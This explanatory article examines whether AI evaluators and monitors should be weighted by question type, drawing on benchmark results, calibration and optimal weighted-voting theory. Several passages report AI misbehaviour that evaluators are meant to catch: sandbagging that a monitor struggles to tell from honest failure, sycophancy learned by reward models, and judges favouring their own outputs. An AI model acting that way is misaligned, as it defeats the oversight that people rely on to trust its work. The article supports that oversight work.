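# Should trust in AI evaluators depend on the type of question being judged?

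## What does it mean to trust an AI evaluator more on some questions than on others?

An AI evaluator is an AI model that scores, compares or checks the output of another AI model. Researchers also call them judges or overseers. Laboratories use them largely because people cannot read everything that AI systems produce. The alignment assessment in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 included tests that generated tens of thousands of transcripts. Experts read hundreds of them by hand, and Anthropic used AI models to help with the review.

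Often several evaluators judge the same item, and someone has to decide how much each verdict should count. One approach weights each evaluator by how often it has been right overall, and another by how often it has been right on similar questions. These approaches can produce very different weights when two evaluators are equally accurate overall but one is much more accurate on the type of question being judged.

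### What AI evaluators do

One common job for an AI evaluator is marking tests. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, and a simple program often cannot mark the answers when they are formulas or long reports. Anthropic used an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, to grade answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions meant to be hard even for specialists. On CritPt, a set of 71 theoretical physics problems, Claude Opus 4.8 compared each solution with a known correct one. DRACO, a benchmark of research reports, leaves the evaluator more room for judgment, because it must decide whether each criterion on a list written by experts has been met. Anthropic cites a finding from the DRACO work that using a different judge can shift absolute scores by 10 to 25 points, although the ranking of the systems stays the same.

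Evaluators also supply the reward signal in training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, receives a score for each, and shifts towards the kind of answer that scored well. The score often comes from a reward model, a separate AI model trained on human judgments of which answers are better. In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) warn that reward models can pick up unintended biases from those judgments, including sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. An evaluator's mistake that would produce a wrong score on a benchmark can, in training, become part of how the new model behaves.

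An OpenAI experiment from June 2026 gives some idea of how much the results of training depend on the reward. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues trained two models on the same conversations and changed only what the reward favoured. Rewarding specific traits such as truthfulness significantly improved results on 7 of 10 tests of alignment and health advice, while rewarding generic helpfulness did not significantly improve results on any of them.

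AI evaluators also monitor models at work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Auto-review, a feature of the company's coding agent, Codex, in which a second model judges whether certain commands are safe to run outside a restricted area and blocks those it judges unsafe. OpenAI also monitors all external use in which Astra operates tools. Its tests suggest that a monitor given only the model's actions would catch many highly destructive ones. The same monitor would have difficulty distinguishing deliberate underperformance from an honest failure, because the actions can look alike. How far to trust the monitor therefore depends on which behavior it is checking for.

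### Reference labels and records

Testers measure an evaluator by comparing its verdicts with reference labels, which are the verdicts they treat as correct. These labels come either from human experts or from an answer that someone can check. For example, the label for code can be the result of running the program, while the label for an essay is usually a person's opinion.

An evaluator's score depends partly on the reliability of the labels it is compared with. OpenAI's developer guide *Reinforcement fine-tuning* advises customers to check whether qualified experts, working independently, reach the same answer before training a model with automated graders. If two experts agree on only 80% of essays, an evaluator that copied one of them perfectly would score only 80% against the other. A low score on essays may therefore reflect a weak evaluator, unreliable labels or both. Technical questions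 can also be flawed. Anthropic had experts correct 31 of the CritPt problem statements for ambiguity, missing information or typing errors.

Two imaginary evaluators, A and B, give pass-or-fail verdicts on code and on essays. A is right on 95% of code questions and 65% of essays, while B is right on 80% of both. These figures are their local records, meaning each evaluator's measured performance on past questions similar to the present one. An overall record is the average over all tested questions. On a test of 100 pieces of code and 100 essays, A gets 95 + 65 = 160 right and B gets 80 + 80 = 160, so both have an overall record of 80%.

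The tie depends on the test's mix of questions. With three code questions for every essay, A's overall record would rise to 87.5% and B's would stay at 80%, though neither evaluator had changed.

A panel is a group of evaluators whose verdicts on the same item are combined. There are three basic ways to weight those verdicts. Equal weighting counts every evaluator the same. Overall weighting gives each evaluator a single weight, based on its overall record, and uses it for every question. Local weighting changes each evaluator's weight with the question, based on its local record. The table shows what each method does with A and B, assuming the records are accurate and a coin toss settles ties.

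| Method | A and B disagree about code | A and B disagree about an essay | Panel accuracy, half code and half essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weighting | Coin toss | Coin toss | 80% |
| Overall weighting | Coin toss | Coin toss | 80% |
| Local weighting | A's verdict stands | B's verdict stands | 87.5% |

Local weighting reaches 87.5% because the panel matches A's 95% on code and B's 80% on essays. Overall weighting does no better than equal weighting here because A and B have the same overall record.

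An evaluator's local record depends on which questions count as similar, and sorting them by subject matter may miss differences that affect how well it judges. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 grades transcripts slightly more leniently when the prompt names Claude as their author. A useful local record for that evaluator might separate transcripts by author, regardless of subject.

### Accuracy, calibration and the log score

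The figures so far measure accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the reference labels. A gave 160 correct verdicts out of 200, so its accuracy is 80%.

Accuracy can be very misleading when one verdict is rare. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with Astra, and its monitor flagged 34 of them for misbehaviour at severity 3 or above on a scale from 0 to 4. A checker that approved every task would agree with the monitor 99.94% of the time while missing all 34 flagged tasks. When problems are this rare, testers have to count missed problems and false alarms separately.

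Many evaluators can also attach a probability to a verdict, and then it matters whether those probabilities are accurate. An evaluator is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. Suppose A always states 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time over the whole test, but 95% of the time on code and 65% on essays. It is underconfident by 15 points on code and overconfident by 15 points on essays, but it looks perfectly calibrated overall because the two errors cancel in the average.

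The log score measures accuracy and calibration together. It is the logarithm of the probability that the evaluator gave to the correct answer. With natural logarithms, a perfect score is 0 and all other scores are negative. An evaluator that gives 80% to the right answer scores ln 0.8, or about −0.22. If it gives 80% to the wrong answer and 20% to the right one, it scores ln 0.2, or about −1.61. The log score penalizes confident mistakes heavily, falling to about −4.61 when the evaluator gives 99% to the wrong answer.

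If A and B both state 80% confidence on every question, they tie again, with an average log score of −0.50. A's score on essays alone is −0.71, slightly worse than the −0.69 it would get by answering fifty-fifty every time. If A instead states 95% on code and 65% on essays, in line with its local records, its verdicts and its 80% accuracy stay the same, but its average log score improves to −0.42, which is better than B's. So a local record is useful even to someone who has only one evaluator, because it shows how much to trust each verdict.

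### Relative weight and absolute trust

An evaluator's track record can inform two decisions that are easy to confuse. One is which evaluator to believe when several disagree (relative weight). The other is whether to accept any of their verdicts or ask a human (absolute trust).

Suppose that a human check costs $1, an undetected mistake costs $10, and the human is always right. A check is then worth paying for whenever the chance of a mistake exceeds 10%. On code, A is wrong 5% of the time, so its verdict can stand without a check. On essays, B deserves more weight than A, but B is still wrong 20% of the time, so the essay should go to a human.

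A question's difficulty can change whether a human should check an evaluator's verdicts without changing which evaluator to choose. Suppose both evaluators' accuracy drops 15 points on difficult code, to 80% for A and 65% for B. A's lead is unchanged, so anyone choosing between them should still choose A. But A's error rate has risen from 5% to 20%, so a human should now check its verdicts. If all evaluators do worse on hard questions, that is a reason to lower absolute trust in them, but not, on its own, a reason to change how they are weighted against each other.

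Weights should change when the gaps between evaluators change. If A dropped to 70% on difficult code while B stayed at 80%, B should now prevail in a disagreement. (In larger panels the exact size of each weight matters too, and because the optimal rule measures gaps in log odds rather than percentage points, an equal fall in points can still move the weights a little.)

Much of what laboratories describe in public concerns absolute trust. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes one such procedure from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded a random sample of 1,000 test transcripts, and the ones it marked as suspicious went to a researcher. The bar was low, since any sign of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) or a score of at least 3 out of 10 for concerning behaviour was enough. With a single grader, Anthropic had no relative weights to set and only had to decide when a person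 should look.

OpenAI's internal monitoring system can page staff who have the power to stop a model's work. Its highest severity level, 4, is for behaviour that forms part of a broader misaligned plan. Outside the artificial cases that OpenAI built to test the monitor, every severity-4 alarm so far has been false. A human should therefore be involved, because the alarm is too unreliable to be treated as a final verdict, but it may still justify paging someone given how serious a real case would be.

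### The case for each kind of record

The argument for local records is that they are more relevant. Someone with an essay to judge has little reason to care how well A judges code. A's overall accuracy of 80% understates its accuracy on code by 15 points and overstates its accuracy on essays by 15 points. The overall figure also depends on the mix of questions the testers chose, which may be very different from the mix the panel will face.

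Defenders of overall records can accept all of this and still object that there is often too little relevant evidence to use. Twenty essays, for example, are too few to reliably distinguish an evaluator that is right 65% of the time from one that is right 80% of the time. An overall record draws on every question in the test. It is also harder to distort, because a developer has to improve the evaluator across many kinds of question to raise it, whereas practice on a few dozen familiar items might be enough to raise a local record. Whoever sorts the questions into types also gains some influence over the weights. And some questions will resemble nothing in the test, which leaves the overall record as the only evidence available.

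Which side is right depends heavily on how much evaluators' true accuracy varies by question type, compared with the noise in their records. If A is 95% accurate on code and 65% on essays, and B is 80% accurate on both, local weighting adds 7.5 points to the panel's accuracy. If A's true figures were instead 82% and 78%, local weighting would add only one point even with perfect knowledge of each evaluator's accuracy, and in a small sample the worse evaluator could easily appear to be the better one.

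## How much does the reliability of AI evaluators vary with the type of question?

The same evaluator can be 20 or 30 percentage points more accurate on one kind of question than on another. If all the evaluators on a panel become less accurate together, that is no reason to change how much weight each one gets. The most useful studies therefore test several evaluators on several kinds of question, which shows whether the evaluators' ranking changes or they all get worse together. Both happen, though published rankings tend to exaggerate how often the changes in ranking matter.

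### Subject and task

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested over 100 evaluators on 1,865 prompts in six domains. In five domains, the evaluator had to pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing would score 25%. The "precise instructions" domain covers demands such as avoiding a certain letter, "focus" covers staying on topic, and "ties" covers questions with several equally good answers. The table shows four of the leading evaluators, with the number of prompts in brackets.

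| Evaluator | Factuality (475) | Precise instructions (160) | Maths (183) | Safety (450) | Focus (495) | Ties (102) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 81.2 | 84.1 |
| LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b | 87.2 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 91.3 | 96.8 | 90.1 | 82.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 81.1 | 79.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 86.2 | 83.7 | 76.5 |

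All four evaluators do worst on precise instructions, but their ranking varies with the type of question. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model, beats the small Skywork reward model by 12 points on maths and trails it by 18 on focus. Sampling noise probably doesn't explain these gaps, which are about three standard errors for maths and more than nine for focus. Using Gemini for maths and Skywork for everything else would have raised the average from 84.1 to 86.2, although that pairing was chosen with the results already known.

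Rankings moved even more in a larger study, though the movement means less than it seems to. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 general-purpose models on three benchmarks. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons of chat answers with human verdicts, and RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, has 2,981 pairs. JudgeBench has 350 pairs in which one answer is objectively correct, drawn from knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *JudgeBench* page. Eleven of the 21 models moved at least four places between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench.

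The accuracies behind those ranks support local records less strongly than the ranks alone do. On MT-Bench, Llama scored 84.1% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 84.8%, a difference well within sampling error. On JudgeBench, Llama scored 66.4% and Opus scored 95.6%. Someone who always preferred Opus to Llama would do no measurably worse on chat answers and 29 points better on the checkable questions. Local records would still help to decide how much weight to give each evaluator, since the weights should be nearly equal on MT-Bench and very unequal on JudgeBench, but they would rarely change which of the two to believe.

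*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, July 2026) reports an audit in which a different AI judge was most accurate on each of three sets of paired answers. GLM-5.1 came first on LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately misleading pairs, with 90.0%. MiniMax-M2.7 led on 894 general pairs from PandaLM with 85.7%, and mimo-v2-pro led on 1,997 pairs from Chatbot Arena with 74.2%. The benefit of a larger model also varied widely. Going from the 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to the 32-billion one raised accuracy from 46.3% to 67.8% on LLMBar but made no real difference on PandaLM (77.9% and 76.9%). The small model's PandaLM score would therefore give almost no warning that it does worse than chance on misleading pairs.

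The best recent evidence that the ranking of evaluators changes with the type of question comes from Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. They gave the same 5,003 items from nine human-marked collections to three inexpensive language models and two decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. Gemini 3.8 Flash beat Perplexity's Decider by 56.9% to 41.1% on whole dialogues but lost to it by 29.8% to 47.1% on learners' essays. Both differences remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The three language models differed less consistently from each other. Gemini led GPT-5.6 Luna by nine points on HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, while about three points separated all three on chemistry answers.

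An evaluator with a strong general record can also be weak in a specialised area. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best chance-corrected agreement with the labels on both MT-Bench and RewardBench. But on child safety, *CAREBench* (2026) found that it was the least stable of the three models on its panel and the least aligned with human annotators.

### Difficult and ambiguous questions

Evaluators sometimes become similarly unreliable on hard questions. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), a benchmark of 3,808 workflows, tested how well six evaluators, from a 20-billion-parameter open model to frontier systems, could judge whether an AI agent had called the right software tools in the right way. All six reportedly scored between 77% and 82% on hard queries when they had no correct answer to consult. Weighting evaluators by reliability would make little difference to a choice between two of them on such queries,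 but a human check would be worth much more than on easy queries.

Ambiguity had the opposite effect in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026), in which ten models marked 600 answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, given the correct answers. Replacing one model with another changed accuracy by an average of 1.2 points across all 600 answers, but by 12.7 points on the 47 ambiguous ones. On those 47, pairs of evaluators that differed only in the model disagreed 36.5% of the time. Some of the 12.7 points must be noise, because they amount to only about six verdicts. The labels for the other 553 answers also favour the evaluators, because the researchers treated a verdict as correct if at least 90% of the evaluator set-ups agreed on it.

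Questions that are hard for AI evaluators are often hard for people too. In *STRIVE* (Baghel, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2026), models generated and judged sentences for psycholinguistic experiments. The sentences describe events ranging from clearly plausible to clearly implausible, and the difficult cases lie in between, such as a hockey player catching a soccer ball by hand on a soccer field. Eight student researchers each rated 120 sentences. Across all the rated sentences, GPT-5.1 agreed with the humans as closely as they agreed with each other, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.53 in both cases (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect). On the somewhat implausible events, where the human ratings varied most, the best evaluator scored only 57%. That score is based on just 30 sentences, so its margin of error is nearly 18 points either way.

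### Questions the evaluator cannot answer

An evaluator may do badly in a subject because it lacks knowledge. If it cannot solve a problem, it may have no good way of telling whether a confident solution is right. Krumdick and colleagues tested this in *No Free Labels* (2025), using 1,200 model responses that humans had marked for correctness, including answers to a new set of finance questions. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* of the paper, evaluators performed poorly on questions they could not answer themselves. Giving them a good human-written answer greatly improved their agreement with the human annotators.

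This would help to explain why JudgeBench separates evaluators so much more than MT-Bench does. Choosing the correct one of two maths solutions is close to solving the problem, which isn't true of choosing the more pleasant chat reply. The same link suggests that when nobody has tested an evaluator's judgements in a subject, how well it answers questions in that subject can serve as an easy substitute. This should work best for questions with a definite answer.

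Giving an AI evaluator the correct answers can make it about equally reliable on factual questions with one answer and those with several, since it mostly has to compare two texts. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), an evaluator with the correct answers in its prompt agreed with a human annotator on 98.0% of questions with a single answer and 99.3% of questions with several. But on some of the tool-calling tasks in *AgentJudgeBench*, reference answers made the evaluators less accurate.

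### The wording of the task and the rating scale

Two evaluators can perform equally badly on one question about a text and very differently on another question about the same text. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) had three models each rate 2,800 explanations of why a request had been denied, then tested whether the ratings separated good explanations, meaning those with advice that would work, from the rest. It measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen good explanation is rated higher than a randomly chosen bad one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

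When the prompt asked whether the stated reasons were correct, GPT-6 Luna, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B were all nearly useless at predicting whether the explanation's advice would work, scoring 0.56 to 0.62. When it asked whether changing the facts named in the explanation would get the request allowed, GPT-6 Luna scored 0.97, Gemma-4-31B 0.92 and Qwen3.8-27B only 0.67. Some improvement is natural because the second question asks directly about the advice, but that can't be the whole reason, since the correctness ratings were also poor at detecting whether an explanation was faithful to the real decision.

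The rating scale matters as well. Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested ten models with twelve combinations of prompt and scale. GLM-5.3 ranked first at rating toxicity under four combinations and ninth under two. Many of these changes in rank reflect small differences, since the average rating was only 0.11 points from the human one on a seven-point scale. Still, a local record collected with one prompt and scale may not apply to another.

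Accuracy also doesn't show whether an evaluator tends to pass wrong answers or fail right ones. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.5 had similar overall accuracy, but on 124 items where nearly all the evaluators agreed, every mistake by Gemini 3.7 Flash was to pass a wrong answer, and every mistake by GPT-5.5 was to fail a right one. One weight per subject can't capture this difference, because a pass from GPT-5.5 is stronger evidence than a pass from Gemini 3.7 Flash, while a fail from GPT-5.5 is weaker evidence.

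### Answer order, length and self-preference

Some biases come from features of the input that should not affect the verdict, such as the order of the answers. In the July 2026 audit, Yang and colleagues swapped the two answers in each LLMBar pair and counted how often the verdict changed. The rate was 32.0% for the smallest Qwen3 model and 14.7% for the much stronger MiniMax-M2.7. Across eight evaluators, the more accurate ones generally had verdicts that changed less often (a correlation of −0.96).

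On ordinary chat answers, position bias has nearly vanished in some models. Norman and colleagues found that the first answer's share of wins differed from one half by 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and by 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. This measure misses changes that cancel out, so a low figure doesn't prove that every verdict is stable. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) likewise found that five language models from 2026 hardly changed their verdicts when the answers swapped places, while all eight decision models they tested did change theirs.

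Yet the same models can show a strong order bias on other material. Opus 4.6 had one of the most visible order effects in *Tampered ML* (2026), where models had to choose between a sound design for a machine-learning study and a copy with a planted flaw. When Opus chose correctly in only one order, its explanation for the correct choice identified the flaw 92.0% of the time. So it could often find the flaw in one order and still choose the flawed design in the other. Claude Haiku 4.5 had only a mild order bias on chat answers, but *BayesJudge* (2026) found 908 order-dependent verdicts from it on pairs of summaries. In 794 of those, it chose whichever summary came second. DeepSeek V4 Flash had 142 such verdicts.

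This is likely because order matters most in close calls. Lukassen and colleagues found that irrelevant cues mainly reversed verdicts that a decision model had low confidence in. If language models behave the same way, their order bias will shrink on any task they come to perform well on, but reappear on harder ones. The bias seems to persist in code. *CodeJudgeBench* (2026) tested 26 models on writing code, repairing it and generating tests, and reported that all were sensitive to changes such as answer order, variable names and misleading comments.

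Length may have little effect on a model's verdicts between natural answers, yet bias them when answers are deliberately padded. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the difference in length and the verdict, at most 0.01 in all 21 models. When Yang and colleagues padded answers with harmless filler, they found a bias of about 0.13 in the MiniMax models and 0.55 in the smallest Qwen3. Style used to be a bigger problem. In *RM-Bench* (2024), the leading reward model scored 28.4% on maths items where style favoured the wrong answer, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Tone can still have a similar effect on decision models. In tests by Lukassen and colleagues, rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%.

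Self-preference has proved harder to remove. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested evaluators on objective criteria that a program could check. Some evaluators were over 50% more likely to wrongly pass an answer that had failed a criterion if the answer was their own. On HealthBench, the bias shifted scores by up to 10 points. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every evaluator ranked its own medical answers higher than outside evaluators did, and hiding the name of each answer's author removed only about 8% of the effect. Evaluators can also favour related models. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), nine of twelve pairings among Qwen-based models showed a preference for another member of the family.

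Self-preference isn't universal. *CAREBench* found no strong sign of it on child safety, and in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* leaving out each evaluator's own explanations barely changed the results. Order bias is easy to correct by running every comparison in both orders. Correcting for self-preference requires either weighting judgments according to who wrote the answer or barring models from judging their own work.

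### Noise and disagreement among human labellers

Small test sets account for some of the apparent variation. For an evaluator that is right 80% of the time, the 95% margin of error is about 8 points on the 102 "ties" prompts in RewardBench 2, 4 points on JudgeBench and under 2 on MT-Bench. Differences of 10 to 30 points between types are larger than these margins, but evaluators that score within a few points of each other often can't be ranked reliably.

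Unreliable labels are a bigger difficulty, as HealthBench shows. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether medical answers met set criteria, and found that the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. OpenAI found that its grader, GPT-4.1, agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other, with agreement ranging from 55% to 75% in both cases. More recent graders haven't clearly passed that level. On 52 cases from the same data, *JHealthBench-L* (2026) reports balanced F1 scores, which count met and unmet criteria equally, of 0.667 to 0.674 for its English-language graders and 0.728 between physicians.

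Physicians' disagreement ranged from 19.2% on whether an answer hedged appropriately to 30.0% on whether it sought missing context. A grader could therefore look worse on context-seeking because the labels there are less reliable. Borgohain and Mariathas also found that topic explains very little of the disagreement. No two of the 26 medical specialties differed significantly, and a model trained on numerical representations of the text predicted disagreement no better than chance. These results suggest that sorting medical questions by specialty may not help much in building local records. An evaluator's own mistakes may be easier to predict, but the study didn't test that.

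Raw scores can give the wrong impression of where AI evaluators have the most room to improve, because the level of human agreement also varies. In the July 2026 audit, the best evaluator on PandaLM had a kappa of 0.75, well below the 0.92 that humans achieved. The best evaluator on a set of technical answers had a kappa of only 0.62, but humans had 0.56, so AI has more room to improve on PandaLM despite its higher score there.

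Measured accuracy also depends on scoring conventions as well as skill. In the essay collection used by Rao and Callison-Burch, 46.8% of the labels were human averages exactly halfway between two levels, which the researchers rounded up. Most of the evaluators were stricter than the human raters on this collection, so harsh marking may explain some of their very low accuracy. Harsh marking is easier to correct than an inability to tell good essays from bad ones. The language models also tended to make the same mistakes as the decision models, which limits what any weighting can achieve.

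Differences in priorities can produce the same confusion. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 21 models compare 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 sources, both overall and on 87 attributes such as clarity and detail. Even when two models chose different winners, they agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. They differed more in how much each attribute counted. Gemma-3-27B, for example, gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. Longer answers also tended to win in one source, Nectar, and lose in another, PPE Best-of-K. An evaluator that favours long answers will therefore have a better record on Nectar, even if it is no more perceptive there.

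Much of that mismatch can be fixed without changing the evaluator. When Cao and colleagues kept each model's attribute judgments but learned new weights for each source, average agreement with the labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 models improved. But new weights won't fix errors of fact. Models that chose different winners agreed on factual accuracy only 64.2% of the time.

### Are the gaps narrowing?

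The strongest models are reliable evaluators on checkable questions. In tests by Norman and colleagues, GPT-4o (released in May 2024) scored 66.7% on JudgeBench, which covers maths, coding and reasoning, and Gemini 3.1 Pro (released in February 2026) scored 96.4%. On MT-Bench, which covers chat, they scored 83.2% and 84.9%. GPT-4o therefore did much worse on checkable questions than on chat, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did better on them. Gemini's remaining errors on chat may largely reflect disagreement among the humans who supplied the labels.

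A recent release date does not guarantee a high score. GPT-5.4 came out a month after Gemini 3.1 Pro and scored 81.2% on JudgeBench, and its smaller version scored 69.6%. Large gaps also remain in the late-2026 results on essays, dialogues and advice. A panel of only the best models would probably gain little from separate weights for maths and coding. The case for weighting by type of question is stronger for panels that include cheaper models or different kinds of evaluator, and for subjects where the evaluators' priorities and marking standards differ from those of the people whose verdicts they are meant to match.

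## When does weighting by question type beat one overall weight in theory?

If we knew each evaluator's true accuracy on every type of question, the best weights that vary by type would do at least as well on average as the best fixed weights, because they could be set the same for every type. The size of the gain is less obvious, because even when accuracy differs greatly between types, varying the weights can leave all the panel's verdicts unchanged.

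### The best way to count independent votes

Suppose several evaluators each pass or fail an answer, their errors are independent, and each is right with a known probability p. Suppose also that "pass" and "fail" are equally likely to be correct beforehand. By Bayes' theorem, each verdict multiplies the odds in its favour by p/(1 − p), which is 9 for an evaluator that is right 90% of the time and 1.5 for one that is right 60% of the time. If a 90% evaluator passes an answer and two 60% evaluators fail it, the odds in favour of a pass are 9/(1.5 × 1.5) = 4 to 1, so a pass is correct 80% of the time.

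Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Each evaluator gets the weight

w = log(p/(1 − p)),

and the side with the larger total wins. This rule always picks the more probable answer, so no other rule makes fewer mistakes on average.

Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, proved that these weights are optimal. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, reported a separate proof and noted that researchers in pattern recognition and automata theory already had the same mathematics. In their example, five group members are right 90%, 90%, 60%, 60% and 60% of the time. A simple majority is right 87.7% of the time, less often than either of the best two members alone, but the weighted vote is right 92.7% of the time. The weighted vote follows the best two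 when they agree and the majority of the other three when they don't.

An evaluator's weight depends only on its own accuracy, not on who else is on the panel. Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983), in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*, restrict the rule to a given type of judgment on which each member's accuracy is stable. On that reading, the theorem already bases weights on accuracy for the type of question being judged, and an overall record is a good substitute only if accuracy doesn't vary much by type.

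Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, regard independence as the rule's only truly restrictive assumption, and AI evaluators often violate it. The assumption that pass and fail are equally likely at the start is easy to drop. If 95% of answers deserve a pass, the count starts at log 19 in favour of a pass, and the evaluators' weights stay the same. An evaluator whose pass and fail verdicts differ in reliability needs a separate weight for each.

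### A worked example

Evaluator C is good at code, while D and E are better at essays. The questions are split evenly between the two types. The weights below use natural logarithms.

| Evaluator | Accuracy on code | Accuracy on essays | Overall accuracy | Code weight | Essay weight | Overall weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 90% | 60% | 75% | 2.20 | 0.41 | 1.10 |
| D | 60% | 80% | 70% | 0.41 | 1.39 | 0.85 |
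| E | 60% | 80% | 70% | 0.41 | 1.39 | 0.85 |

With overall weights, the result is a simple majority vote, because even C's weight of 1.10 is less than the combined 1.69 of D and E. On code, the majority is right if C is right and at least one of the others is too (0.9 × 0.84), or if C is wrong and both others are right (0.1 × 0.36), which gives an accuracy of 79.2%. The same calculation for essays gives 83.2%, so the average is 81.2%.

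With local weights, C's weight of 2.20 on code exceeds D and E's combined 0.81. C therefore decides every code question, and the panel gets 90% of them right. On essays, any two evaluators still outvote the third, so accuracy stays at 83.2%. The average rises 5.4 points to 86.6%.

The whole gain comes from code, even though the weights also changed on essays. C's essay weight is less than half its overall weight, while D's and E's essay weights are much higher than their overall weights. But the same pairs of evaluators still win, so every essay gets the same verdict. Shapley and Grofman point out that very different sets of weights can define the same winning coalitions. On code, the two methods disagree only when D and E both oppose C, which happens on 18% of code questions. C is right on 14.4% of code questions and wrong on 3.6% in these cases, so following C adds 10.8 percentage points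 on code, or 5.4 over all questions.

With three evaluators that are all better than chance, a simple majority vote is optimal unless the best evaluator's odds of being right exceed the product of the other two's odds. (*Conditions for the optimality of simple majority decisions in pairwise choice situations* covers panels of any size.) On code, the other two each have odds of 1.5, so C's odds must exceed 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, which means an accuracy above about 69%. If C were right on 75% of code questions, local weights would add only 3 percentage points of accuracy. At 65% they would add nothing, though C would still be the best evaluator of code.

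Large panels may have less to gain from any weighting. By Shapley and Grofman's figures, a simple majority of 13 independent evaluators is right 99.3% of the time if each is right 80% of the time. Panels of AI models rarely come close to that accuracy because their errors overlap.

### Better probabilities without better verdicts

On essays, local weights make the panel's confidence more accurate but don't change any verdicts. When D and E agree against C on an essay, they are right 91% of the time. The local weights imply exactly that probability, but the overall weights imply only 64%. When C sides with D against E, the majority is right 60% of the time, but the overall weights imply 75%. Local weights therefore improve the average log score on essays from −0.44 to −0.36. On code, they improve it from −0.42 to −0.31.

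The choice of weights affects when to ask a human. With weights by question type and the earlier threshold of a 10% chance of a mistake, the panel's verdict needs no human check when D and E agree against C on an essay. Someone using the overall weights would ask a human to check every such essay.

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, prove a general result about the cost of ignoring a feature of the question. The feature they have in mind is difficulty, but the algebra works for any feature D that does not itself give away the correct answer Y. If X stands for the evaluators' votes, the cost is

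I(Y; D | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, D).

Each H is the remaining uncertainty about the correct answer, which equals the best achievable average log score with its sign reversed. Ignoring the type of question can't improve that score. In the example, it lowers the score by about 0.09, from −0.34 to −0.43.

Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, found a similar difference between verdicts and probabilities on real panels of AI judges. Dropping the weakest judges could improve raw accuracy, but after calibration, keeping all of them gave better probabilities on all four benchmarks tested than keeping only the five most accurate.

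### Below-chance evaluators and questions with several answers

If p is below one half, the weight is negative, so a vote for a pass counts as evidence for a fail. As Li points out, an evaluator that is right 30% of the time is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time, provided someone knows which it is. An evaluator's overall record can hide accuracy below one half on one type of question. For the smallest Qwen3 model, the accuracies in the July 2026 audit correspond to weights of 1.26 on general pairs and −0.15 on deliberately misleading ones. The second weight isn't clearly below zero, so a weight near zero would be safer than reversing the model's votes on misleading pairs, though either would be better than a large positive weight.

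The formula also changes when there are more than two possible answers. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) extended the optimal weights to this case in *Beyond Majority Voting*, and *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) gives them as log(pm/(1 − p)), where m is the number of wrong answers. This assumes that an evaluator that errs is equally likely to pick any wrong answer. Compared with the two-answer formula, every evaluator's weight goes up by log m, which makes the weights more equal in relative terms.

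That can reverse a verdict. On the code questions, C outweighs D and E together when there are two, three or four possible answers. With five they tie exactly, and with six D and E win. Two evaluators that err independently are unlikely to choose the same wrong answer when there are many options, so their agreement becomes stronger evidence. The number of permitted answers is therefore a reason to vary how the panel counts votes, even if no evaluator's accuracy changes.

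### The gain from choosing the best model for each input

Yao, Pirš and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian hierarchical stacking*, asked how much local choice can add when models give probabilities and the aim is a good log score. They start from stacking, which averages the models' probabilities using the weights that maximise the average log score. Ordinary stacking uses the same weights for every input, so it is a form of overall weighting. A weighted average can never be more confident than its most confident member, unlike the voting rule above, where log-odds votes can add up to more confidence than any one evaluator has.

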